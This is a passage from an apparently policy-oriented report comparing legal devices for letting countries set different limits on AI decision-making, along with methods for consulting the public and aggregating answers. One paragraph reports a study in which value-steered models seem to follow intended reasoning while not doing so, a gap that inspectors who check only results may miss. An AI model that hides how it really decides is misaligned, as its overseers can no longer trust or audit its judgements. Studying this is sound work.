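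Governments may agree on this commitment so easily because it mostly settles who is to blame afterwards. A general can accept responsibility for a weapon at level 4, and a minister can accept it for a program that refuses benefits without review. The commitment therefore does not forbid any particular system.

A second commitment is that people seriously affected by a decision should be able to learn something about it and challenge it. Most of the civilian texts include this commitment, but Japan's AI law and the texts on weapons do not. Among the texts that include it, similar wording can create very different duties.

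| Words | A demanding version | A weak version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision "solely" by machine | In the EU since the SCHUFA ruling, a score counts if the lender draws strongly on it | Any human signature takes a decision outside the rule, as some organisations would like |
| Review | In Britain, a human must step in on request | In Brazil, another program may do it |
| Human oversight | Under the EU's AI Act, trained people can override the system and stop it | Under the Council of Europe's convention, governments choose the form |
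| Human control of a weapon | For the ICRC, limits on targets, area and time, with supervision | On China's 2018 description, little more than a way to stop it |

The draft minimum goes beyond what the texts have in common. Its first clause, review by a human with the power to replace the result, resembles the British rule and the protection that Article 22 gives bank customers. The second clause requires control before irreversible harm, and only UNESCO's non-binding recommendation applies anything similar to decisions in general. The EU's AI Act comes close to the third clause by requiring overseers with real authority. None of the provisions compared here has an equivalent of the fourth clause, a duty to correct an error for everyone it affected. An agency like Michigan's could therefore comply with most of these provisions without reopening its old accusations.

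## Allowing different limits above the minimum

The draft minimum rules out level 4 and leaves most other choices open. Both a country that requires a judge to hear every burglary case and one that provides a judge on request can sign it. Lawyers have several devices that let such countries share a rule while setting different limits. These vary mainly in who chooses the stricter or looser limit and what happens when someone abuses that choice.

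### A floor that countries may exceed

Under minimum harmonisation, countries agree on the least that each must do, and any of them may do more. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) works this way for people who drive, deliver or clean through an app. Qualified staff must monitor the software that manages these workers, who number more than 28 million, and the workers can contest automated decisions, according to the Council statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council formally adopts platform directive to improve working conditions* (2024). Only a human may close a worker's account, which rules out levels 2 to 4 for what amounts to dismissal. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, and they may adopt rules that favour workers more.

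A legal minimum gives countries less freedom than it seems to if the same law also limits what they can add, as the EU's AI Act does. Public bodies must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that this duty is a minimum, so a country may demand a more thorough assessment. But the duties of the companies that build the systems are fully harmonised, so a country cannot add its own. A parliament that wanted caseworkers to read a claimant's account before seeing the program's result could probably order its own agencies to work that way, but it could not require every product on the market to enforce that sequence.

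Employers face more layers of rules. The European Union left national labour law untouched when it wrote the Act, and Cristofolini reads the Act as a workplace minimum that unions and employers can improve on through collective agreements. In *AI at work* (2026), the German employers' confederation BDA asks the EU to delete the Act's duty to tell employees about high-risk AI, arguing that other law already requires this. BDA has an obvious interest in fewer duties, but a company operating in several countries does have to check every layer.

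### A court that decides how much latitude to give

The margin of appreciation is the latitude an international court gives states in applying a shared right. *Allowing the Right Margin* calls it the "room for manoeuvre" that the European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities. In 1976, for example, the court let Britain seize a Danish schoolbook with advice about sex, although readers in several other European countries could buy it. The court reasoned that Europe had no uniform conception of morals.

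In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights said that the margin of appreciation is narrower when a right is crucial to someone's intimate life or identity, and wider when European countries disagree about how important an interest is or how best to protect it.

Police in England had kept the fingerprints and DNA of an 11-year-old boy acquitted of attempted robbery, and of a man whose harassment case never reached a verdict. The government reported that DNA profiles police would once have had to destroy had produced matches in 13,079 offences, including 109 murders. It also argued that because Britain led Europe in using DNA, the practice of less advanced countries mattered little.

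The court accepted that the database helped to fight crime but still ruled against Britain. Only England, Wales and Northern Ireland kept the data of any suspect, of any age, indefinitely. Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted people only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, and normally for three years. The consensus among other European states narrowed Britain's margin, and the court added that a state claiming "a pioneer role" in new technology bears "special responsibility" for striking the right balance. On that reasoning, the first European country to let a program set criminal sentences could not defend itself by saying that its neighbours were behind. The European Court of Human Rights' *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by the court's staff for judges, quotes the statement about pioneers at the start but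 does not predict how the court will decide cases about AI.

The margin has two weaknesses for a drafter. When a technology is new, few countries have a rule about it, so there may be no consensus to narrow the margin. Consensus is also less decisive than the DNA case suggests. *Shaping Rights Through European Consensus or Trend* found that a consensus or trend shaped the right in question in some 27 of 424 judgments by the court's Grand Chamber over 25 years, or about 6%. *The relationship between European consensus, the margin of appreciation and the legitimacy* (Vogiatzis, 2019) found that consensus and the width of the margin often go together, but not always.

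The other weakness is delay. People must go through their national courts first, and the two applicants in the DNA case waited more than seven years after their arrests in 2001. Governments also wrote the margin into the preamble of the European Convention on Human Rights in August 2021. Molbæk-Steensig, in *Subsidiarity does not win cases*, connects this with greater deference to governments, which a former president of the court called an "Age of Subsidiarity".

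### Reservations and optional scope

A reservation lets a state join a treaty while excluding or changing part of it for itself. Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000 on the condition that Islamic law would prevail wherever the two conflicted. Several European governments objected that the condition was so general that it was hard to tell what Saudi Arabia had agreed to.

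The Council of Europe's AI convention allows only one reservation, which lets federal states limit how far the treaty binds their provinces. Parties get most of their latitude from choosing how much the treaty covers. Each party can amend its declaration about private companies at any time, so Norway could withdraw its promise to apply the full duties to private companies without leaving the treaty. Parties may also exclude activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law.

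Negotiators can weaken a treaty while making room for differences. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) compares the treaty's published drafts. Early drafts covered private companies directly and gave people a right to human review, but both provisions were gone by July 2023. She cites a claim that states from outside the Council of Europe, such as the United States, diluted the safeguards, but their influence is hard to document because governments' positions are secret. She also argues that abstract duties need not be weak, since this treaty ties them to existing human-rights law.

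Optional scope fails when a government gets credit for signing the treaty and then does little. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), meaning that the treaty is binding in form but has so far worked mainly as a signal. Before ratification, signing only obliges a government not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and a government with weak rules on hiring software could comply by doing nothing.

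### Accepting another country's approval

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts what another has approved under its own rules. The best-known case concerns Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with less than 20% alcohol. Germany required such drinks to have at least 25%. In 1979 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany must admit a drink sold lawfully in France unless it had a strong reason not to, such as public health. For AI, mutual recognition could let a German hospital use a stroke program that French inspectors had tested, without a second test.

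Relying on another country's assessment works better for facts about a product than for choices about who decides. German doctors can use French evidence on how many clots a program misses if their patients and scanners are similar. But a country that had to accept a neighbour's approval of level 3 sentencing would also have to accept the neighbour's view of how much mercy matters.

Mutual recognition also makes everyone depend on the weakest inspector. A German inspection body certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, which allowed PIP to sell its implants throughout Europe. In 2010 French officials found that the company had been filling implants with industrial silicone. Many AI medical products reach European hospitals through the same system of certificates.

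### Letting each person choose a human

A law can also let the person affected by a decision choose the limit. California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that let people opt out of fully automated decisions about jobs, loans and some other matters. Companies must comply from January 2027. However, a company may refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, so people who wanted level 1 may get level 3.

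New York City's law on hiring software gives candidates even less. Employers must tell them how to request a different selection process, but don't have to provide one. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper, checked 391 employers and found only 13 with the required notice. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so a missing notice doesn't prove that an employer broke it.

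Even a real choice can fail if asking for a human has drawbacks. The human may take three weeks longer, or a candidate may fear that asking makes her look difficult. The default matters too, as the consumer surveys showed. The arrangement also works only if most people don't ask for a human. If everyone asks for a caseworker, caseworkers will have to handle every case, as they did before the agency bought the program.

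### Varying the answers inside one model

Developers can also make a single model respond differently to people with different values, which they call pluralistic alignment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with aligning every model to a "Silicon Valley default". In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of pluralistic alignment.

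- *Overton pluralism*: the model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
- *Steerable pluralism*: the model answers from a stated outlook, such as that of a Confucian.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model's answers match a population's. If 60% of people in a country say yes, the model says yes about 60% of the time.

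Models were still poor at giving several defensible views in 2025. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* surveyed about 1,200 Americans on whether eight models' answers represented their views, and on average the models covered only 35% to 41% of the distinct viewpoints. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to give several defensible views by itself. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

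Matching a population is hard too. *SimBench* (2025) scored models on how closely they reproduced the spread of human answers in 20 datasets, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than treating every answer as equally likely. The best model scored about 41. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many researchers have measured the mismatch but few have tried to correct it. One prominent attempt uses a separate model for each community and weights it by the community's size, for example by the numbers of Democrats and Republicans. This works only if each model represents its community well, which is difficult to test.

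A model steered towards particular values can appear to follow them when it does not. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied models that make decisions under different organisations' policies. In one field, models reached similar accuracy even though they followed the intended reasoning to very different degrees. An inspector who looks only at results may therefore not notice which values a model applies, and two models that agree on last year's cases may disagree on the next unusual one.

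*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks developers to state whether they measure success by everyone's judgements, a country's or a smaller group's. It lists sampling, aggregation and generalisation among the unsolved problems. Most disagreement about AI is between people in the same country, so a model steered to "the Egyptian view" would misrepresent many Egyptians.

None of this changes who has the authority to decide. Suppose that 70% of people in a country would excuse a disability claimant who missed a deadline because of a family catastrophe. A benefits program that matched this distribution would excuse seven in ten such claimants and refuse the other three at random. A program steered to the majority's outlook would excuse them all, but somebody has to choose that outlook and write the instruction. A program that sets out every reasonable answer could help a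 caseworker at level 1, but someone still has to accept or refuse the claim. If the program decides alone, a claimant it wrongly refuses has nobody to turn to, however well the program reflects local values.

### One hiring program in three countries

A haulage company uses one program to screen driver applicants in countries A, B and C, all of which apply the draft minimum. In A, a recruiter must decide on every application (level 1). In B, the program's rejection stands unless a recruiter objects (level 2). In C, rejections go out at once (level 3). In all three countries, the minimum gives rejected applicants the right to ask for a human review.

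The company gets 10,000 applications a year in each country. Suppose a recruiter needs 6 minutes to read an application, 1 minute to glance at one and 20 minutes to review a rejection. If 3% of applicants ask for a review, the reviews take 100 hours in each country. Reading every application adds 1,000 hours in A, and glancing at every application adds about 167 in B. The total for the three countries is about 1,470 hours. Following A's rule everywhere would take 3,300 hours, and following C's rule everywhere would take 300.

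Lina lives in C and applies online for a job in A. The program rejects her because she has not worked for two years. She spent that time looking after her father. What happens next depends on the device.

| Device | Limit on Lina's application | Cost to the company | Cost to Lina |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum harmonisation, if the law follows the job | A's (level 1) | Three procedures, about 1,470 hours | A recruiter decides, but she may have to complain in a foreign country |
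| Margin of appreciation | A's, unless a court finds that it violates a right | The same hours, and a new procedure if the law changes after a judgment | Years in A's courts before an international court will hear her |
| Optional scope | A's national law; the treaty's full duties count only if A extends them to companies | The same hours, and keeping track of each country's declaration | She has to find out what A declared, and A can amend it |
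| Mutual recognition of C's approval | C's (level 3) | One procedure, 300 hours | She has to ask for a review, but can complain at home |
| Individual choice, with level 3 as the default | Whichever she picks | 600 hours if one in ten asks for a recruiter first | She has to know about the choice and dare to use it |

A minimum alone does not determine which country's law Lina can rely on, so drafters also need a rule on which country's limit applies. If that were the applicant's home country instead of the country where the job is, Lina would get only C's level 3, while someone living near her new employer would get a recruiter for the same job. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers companies outside the EU if they use a system whose output is used in the EU.

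Mutual recognition most affects people who never cross a border. A driver who lives in A and applies for a job in A loses the recruiter A's parliament wanted him to have, and may have to take his complaint to an authority in C. The hours also don't measure the quality of the recruiters' work, since A's recruiters could spend their 6 minutes agreeing with the program.

Lina can use few of these protections if she doesn't know that a program rejected her. According to National Law Review, the EU's directive on platform work requires companies to tell candidates in advance that they will use AI in recruitment. The directive covers only platform companies, so a common rule for hiring would have to extend that duty to other employers.

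### How the freedom to differ can go wrong

Countries may loosen their limits to attract business. The European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties, including those on hiring, after complaints from industry and difficulties in national governments, according to Mondaq's *Employers set to benefit from proposed changes to EU AI Act*. Brazil's president cited the needs of start-ups when he vetoed human review. These cases are good evidence that business pressure weakens limits, but weaker evidence that countries are undercutting one another. Strict rules can also spread, as California's car emissions rules did to other states, according to the political scientist David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995). The risk of undercutting is greater for hiring and credit than for courts and benefits offices, which cannot move abroad.

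Large markets can also spread their rules to other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Companies follow EU rules everywhere if they cannot afford to leave the EU market and one version of a product is cheaper than two. Yusifli (2024) suggests that the AI Act could influence international standards in this way. The haulage example suggests that software features are more likely to spread than staffing requirements. Once the company's developers have built an override button for A, providing it in B and C costs almost nothing. Recruiters cost money in every country, so the company would save 1,830 hours of their time by applying A's rule only in A. Small countries may therefore get the button but no recruiters to use it.

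Some governments will invoke culture to protect their own use of AI, and a reservation as broad as Saudi Arabia's would let them. Often they won't need to, because they are outside the treaty or, if inside it, can usually appeal to national security. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against Russia over its police's use of facial recognition to find a man who had held a one-person protest in the Moscow metro, but Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction in September 2022. (Biometric Update's *ECJ hits Russia with human rights violations due to facial recognition use* reports the ruling but confuses the court with the EU's.) A drafter can make appeals to culture and national security less useful by requiring each exemption to name a specific use and expire after a few years.

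A country's freedom to set its own limits can also burden its minorities. In 2014 the Strasbourg court upheld France's ban on full-face veils, which only about 1,900 women wore in 2009. The court gave France a wide margin although Belgium was the only other country with such a ban, and two judges dissented. A limit on AI can similarly burden people who prefer a program or people who prefer a human. A driver who expects recruiters to dislike his surname may prefer the program, but country A gives him a recruiter anyway. Given the gap between men and women in the 35-country survey, a national rule for or against AI teachers would go against what a large group wants. Letting individuals choose helps, as long as nobody else bears the consequences.

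### Matching the device to the decision

A drafter can first check whether a decision could kill or seriously harm people in other countries. If it could, countries need a common limit and cannot be left to choose what it covers, because those people had no say in the national limit. If the effects stay inside the country, the drafter can then check whether an error can be reversed. If it cannot, protection has to come before the decision, with a court that may rule seven years later only as a backstop. Finally, the less able people are to go elsewhere, the less a drafter should rely on their market choices and the more on rights they can use against the body that decides.

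| Decision | Can an error be reversed? | Does it affect outsiders? | Can the person leave? | Suitable device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack by an autonomous weapon | No | Yes | No | One common limit, with no reservations |
| Criminal sentence | Not the time served | Rarely | No | A floor that countries may exceed, with a court that leaves a narrow margin on the right to a hearing |
| Benefit refusal | Usually, with back payment | Rarely | No | A floor that countries may exceed, and a caseworker for anyone who asks |
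| Stroke diagnosis | Often not | Rarely | Not in an emergency | Mutual recognition of tests; national rules on who decides; patients may record a choice in advance |
| Hiring or credit | Mostly | Sometimes, across borders | Usually, unless every firm uses the same program | Mutual recognition of tests, the law of the place where the job or loan is, and a choice of a human |
| A chatbot's advice on a moral question | Usually, since the user can ignore it | Rarely | Yes | Variation inside the product |

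The answers can change. For example, if every bank comes to rely on the same credit score, the drafter should treat credit more like a benefit claim and give applicants the right to a human reviewer who can change the result.

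## Consulting the public and combining conflicting answers

A government that may handle benefit claims at either level 1 or level 3 still has to pick one, and some of its citizens will dislike the choice. A rule or procedure is legitimate if people who disagree with the result still have reason to respect it. A public consultation can help make the choice legitimate, but its designers have to decide who takes part, who writes the questions, what participants learn beforehand, whether they discuss the questions, how to combine their answers, and who has to respond to the results. Several of these decisions can change the outcome even if nobody's opinion changes.

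### Who takes part

*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reports the results of an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Players chose who would die, for example two elderly passengers or a child on the crossing. Players in 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million of these choices. The game randomly varied the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected whom players spared. Players generally saved humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries.

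The random variation makes these good estimates for the people who played. They are poor estimates for any country's public, because the players chose themselves, and many were young, male and college-educated. The number of answers does little to fix this. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed why in 2018. Let *f* be the share of a population that answers and *ρ* the correlation between answering and holding the opinion in question. A self-selected sample then estimates the average opinion about as accurately as a random sample of size

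*n* = *f* / (1 − *f*) × 1 / *ρ*².

If 1% of American voters answer, which is about 2.3 million people, and the correlation is only 0.005, *n* is about 400.

The Moral Machine also forced players to value some lives over others. In a 2020 reply, the psychologists Bigman and Gray added an option to treat the characters equally, and most people chose it for features such as sex and social status. The game's results can therefore suggest which distinctions people notice and whether players from different places weigh them differently, but they don't show that a country's people want cars to spare executives over homeless people.

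Random samples avoid the worst of this problem but have smaller problems of their own. Meta has held several forums on AI with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2024 nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes the sample as representative by gender, but a sample can match a country's gender balance and still contain few poor or rural people.

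Participants also drop out of consultations. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national exercise in which 1,068 people answered the first survey, 570 entered the deliberating or control group, and 271 completed the survey after the deliberation. If those who dropped out cared less about AI than those who stayed, the final answers overrepresent people interested in AI.

Small samples make comparisons between places difficult. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberation on the Colorado AI Act, a state law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as jobs, health care and housing. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Even with random sampling, chance alone could produce a gap of 15 percentage points between participant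 groups of these sizes. A Colorado legislator could therefore learn whether a proposal was very unpopular at home, but not whether Coloradans were slightly more cautious than other Americans.

A representative sample of the public may contain very few of the people a decision affects. Australia's disability scheme supports just under 3% of the population, so a random sample of 500 Australians would include about 14 people on the scheme, or fewer if it left out children. An agency that wants to know what claimants think of automatic refusals has to recruit extra claimants and report their answers separately. It can then weight those answers to match claimants' true share of the population when it estimates what the whole public thinks.

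### Who writes the questions

The organisers of the 2024 Meta forum asked, "How should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" That wording presupposes that agents should do so. Participants can ask for restrictions, but the option of having no such agents comes up only if they raise it. The Collective Intelligence Project, which advised a later forum, framed the subject more openly in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, asking what leeway and limits agents should have and how to weigh convenience against privacy and oversight.

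An agency could do the same thing with benefit claims by asking "How should a program explain a refusal?" instead of "May a program refuse a claim if nobody has read the file?" The first question presupposes that a program may refuse people, so the answers could fill a long and sincere report on clear letters without addressing what claimants care about most.

Organisers can also frame a consultation through the examples they pick. OpenAI wanted public comment on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that the company showed people prompts on sensitive subjects, each with four possible answers, instead of asking them to read the document. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked the answers to 5 to 20 prompts each and explained their rankings. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to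 read English.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. OpenAI was probably comparing pairs of answers, in which case random choices would have agreed half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences may also have raised the figure. The method measures agreement only on the prompts that the company selected. Someone who mainly objects to chatbots giving medical advice at all cannot express that by ranking four answers to a medical question, unless one of them is a refusal.

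### What participants learn, and whether they talk

Most people have never thought about who should overrule a benefits program, so an ordinary poll partly records guesses. A deliberative poll is meant to measure what they would think after considering the question. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing materials, and divide them into small groups to discuss specific proposals. The groups question experts who disagree with one another, and then everyone retakes the survey. A control group takes the survey both times without the discussion, which helps separate the effect of deliberating from the effects of the news and of answering the same questions twice.

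In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States took part in the Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they also wanted people to know when they are dealing with an agent. In both countries, participants preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture over standard ones, but wanted the agent to ask about norms instead of inferring them from location or language. Asking makes sense given how much people within one country disagree.

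Another forum that month shows in more detail how opinions change. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the answers 319 Americans gave before and after discussing AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The glasses decide on their own when to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
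| The glasses decide what to record but ask first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% | 14.9% → 4.4% |
| The wearer controls all recording | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% |
| Governments decide how people use the glasses in public | 31.6% → 38.9% | 48.8% → 46.4% | 10.6% → 3.2% |
| No rules for use in public | 35.8% → 24.3% | 47.9% → 64.5% | 8.3% → 0.4% |

Opposition to recording without permission rose by 18 points, but support for it fell by only about 2, so most of the new opponents had apparently been undecided or in the middle. Support for government rules rose by 7.3 points while "don't know" fell by 7.4, and the average rating hardly changed. Describing this as growing support for regulation would be technically correct but fairly misleading. The drop in support for having no rules is better evidence that people changed their minds, because undecided people forming an opinion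 could not alone have caused it.

Participants also distinguished more sharply between settings after talking. The share who wanted a workplace or school to set its own rules for the glasses rose from 62.7% to 80.4%, and the share who wanted people to decide for themselves in private rose from 70.3% to 83.5%. This is a reason to consult people about one kind of decision at a time. A forum in India also discussed the glasses. Participants in both countries wanted users to control the data, but they differed on oversight by governments and institutions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*.

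Discussion can narrow some disagreements. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, studied a 2023 forum on chatbots with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and found that the views of AI users and non-users moved closer together. But each country deliberated separately, so the forum could not test whether Germans and Brazilians, for example, would converge if they had to explain their views to each other.

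### One set of answers, several results

An aggregation rule turns many people's answers into one collective answer. Suppose countries A, B and C want a common rule for benefit claims and have asked their people to name the least strict arrangement they would accept. A has 100 million people, B has 30 million and C has 10 million.

| Laxest acceptable arrangement | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
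| AI alone (level 4) | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Review on request (level 3) | 25% | 45% | 28% |
| A human decides (level 1) | 15% | 25% | 52% |

Assume for now that anyone who accepts a laxer arrangement also accepts a stricter one. In millions, the number of people who accept AI alone is

0.60 × 100 + 0.30 × 30 + 0.20 × 10 = 60 + 9 + 2 = 71,

or 50.7% of 140 million. Review on request is acceptable to everyone in the top two rows, which is 85% of A, 75% of B and 48% of C. That makes 85 + 22.5 + 4.8 = 112.3 million people, or 80.2%. Everyone accepts a human decision.

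| Aggregation rule | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The laxest arrangement that most people accept, whichever country they live in | AI alone | 50.7% accept it |
| The choice of the median country | Review on request | The laxest arrangement with majority support is AI alone in A, review in B and a human decision in C |
| The laxest arrangement that a majority in every country accepts | A human decides | Only 48% of people in C accept review |
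| The arrangement that the most people accept | A human decides | Nobody rejects it |

People's opinions are the same in every row of this table. A's government will say that each person should count equally, and C's will say that 100 million foreigners should not decide how C treats its sick. Both principles are reasonable, and the European Union combines them for most of its laws by requiring the support of at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the population. If each government follows its own majority, AI alone fails under that rule because only one country supports it. Review passes with the support of two countries that have 93% of the population.

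Some of these results are also less certain than they look. If 59% of people in A, rather than 60%, accepted AI alone, the total would be exactly half, not a majority. A survey of 1,000 people in A has a margin of error of about 3 points. The 48% in C is also within 3 points of 50%. Errors of this size would not change the table's other two results.

Under AI alone, 69 million people would live with an arrangement they reject, including 8 million of the 10 million people in C. The draft minimum bars level 4, so countries that had signed it would not put AI alone to a vote. They would still have to defend that exclusion to the 71 million people who accept AI alone.

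### When people see a human decision as a harm

Often, not everyone accepts the stricter arrangement. Someone whose local officials take bribes may see a requirement that a human decide as a threat, and someone who needs the money this week may see it as too long a delay.

Suppose that nine in ten of the people who accept AI alone reject a compulsory human decision. These objectors make up 54% of A, 27% of B and 18% of C, so a human decision is acceptable to 46%, 73% and 82%. No arrangement now has a majority in every country, because a human decision lacks one in A, review lacks one in C, and AI alone lacks one in both B and C. If a common rule needs a majority in every country, none can be adopted, and each country keeps its existing arrangement, which suits any government that already likes its own.

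Review on request now has the widest acceptance. It still has 80.2%, while the human decision has fallen to 76.1 million people, or 54.4%. Review takes the lead once more than 27.7 million of the 71 million people who accept AI alone reject the human decision. That is about 39% of them, well below nine in ten. Surveys should therefore ask people whether they would object to having a human imposed on them, as well as how much automation they would tolerate, because drafters need to know both.

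### What the impossibility theorems imply

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings can do everything people might reasonably want. With three or more options, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent collective ranking, whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
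- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting fails by going in circles. Imagine three equally large groups.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who want speed | AI alone | Review on request | A human decides |
| People who want a safeguard at low cost | Review on request | A human decides | AI alone |
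| People who want equal treatment | A human decides | AI alone | Review on request |

The last group dislikes review most because review favours confident people who write good letters. Two of the three groups prefer AI alone to review, two prefer review to a human decision, and two prefer a human decision to AI alone. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore pick the winner. If the first vote is between AI alone and a human decision, the human decision wins and then loses to review. If the first vote is between review and a human decision, review wins and then loses to AI alone.

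Majority voting among these three options can go in circles only if some people like the middle one least. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that there is no such cycle if the options lie on one line, such as from strict to lax, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. People who fear biased officials usually fit that pattern, since they prefer AI alone, then review, then a compulsory human decision. A drafter can check how many respondents rank review last before worrying about Arrow's theorem. If there are few, the median person's favourite beats every other option. If there are many, the drafter should publish the voting order before anyone votes, or change what the ballot asks. Asking people how strongly they object gives more information than a ranking, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate.

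In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a result about judgments that is similar to Arrow's theorem about preferences. It matters to any body that has to give reasons for its decisions. Suppose three governments agree that level 3 is acceptable only if the program is accurate enough and reviews are quick enough.

| Government | Accurate enough? | Quick enough? | Permit level 3? |
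| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each government's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the principle that all three accept. List and Pettit proved that no procedure, including majority voting, can treat all members equally, handle every question in the same way, and give complete and consistent answers for every possible set of views.

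The three governments can vote on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, which would permit level 3 even though two of them think it unacceptable. Or they can vote on the conclusion and take no collective position on the reasons, which is an incompletely theorised agreement. Claimants need reasons to contest a rule, which favours voting on the reasons. But a government asked to accept a result that most members oppose will want to have agreed to that procedure beforehand. Each member's reasons are worth recording either way. If B speeds up its reviews, its answer should change, and level 3 would then have a majority on every question.

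### Rules that look for agreement across groups

Some newer methods for combining answers favor those that opposed groups share. Polis, a free online tool, lets participants write short statements and vote on other people's. It sorts people into groups by how they voted, and can rank statements by multiplying the rates of agreement in each group. For example, one statement might get 90% agreement in one group and 30% in the other, while a second gets 60% in both. Both average 60%, but the products are 0.27 and 0.36, so the second statement ranks higher.

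Treating the three countries as groups shows how this works for levels of delegation. Under the original assumption, the human decision wins because everyone accepts it. Once some people see it as a harm, the scores are

- AI alone: 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.036
- Review on request: 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.48 = 0.306
- A human decides: 0.46 × 0.73 × 0.82 = 0.275

Review wins narrowly. The method gives C's 10 million people as much influence as A's 100 million, which A may dispute.

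Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a related idea. It models each rating that a user gives a note as

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

If only people on one side like a note, the viewpoint term accounts for their ratings, and the helpfulness term stays low. X shows a note publicly once its helpfulness term passes a threshold, which usually requires support from people who tend to disagree with each other.

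These rules are good at finding common ground but don't protect small minorities well. Disability claimants are too few to form a group in most national consultations, so both large groups could vote down what claimants need. Vague statements also do well under these rules. "AI should respect people" would win support from almost any opposing groups, but it would fail the drafter's test, which is to name a system that the clause forbids.

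The best-known use of Polis to shape a model took place in 2023, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes the exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, as an attempt to capture the public's values. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers selected, merged and reworded the statements with wide support, then trained one small model on the resulting constitution and another on Anthropic's own. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The two models were similarly capable, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

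Anthropic did not use the public constitution in its products, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Its own staff drafted the much longer January 2026 version, with comments from outside experts. The closest successors to the 2023 project are OpenAI's survey and the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, which cover many more countries but do not let participants write a constitution.

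Software can also draft the agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group write their opinions, and the machine drafts a group statement, which it revises after they criticise it. Participants endorsed its statements more strongly than those of human mediators, and their groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions. According to *AI Mediation for Deliberation*, the system writes many candidate statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and holds a simulated election. Because participants don't cast these votes themselves, they need a real chance to reject the winning statement.

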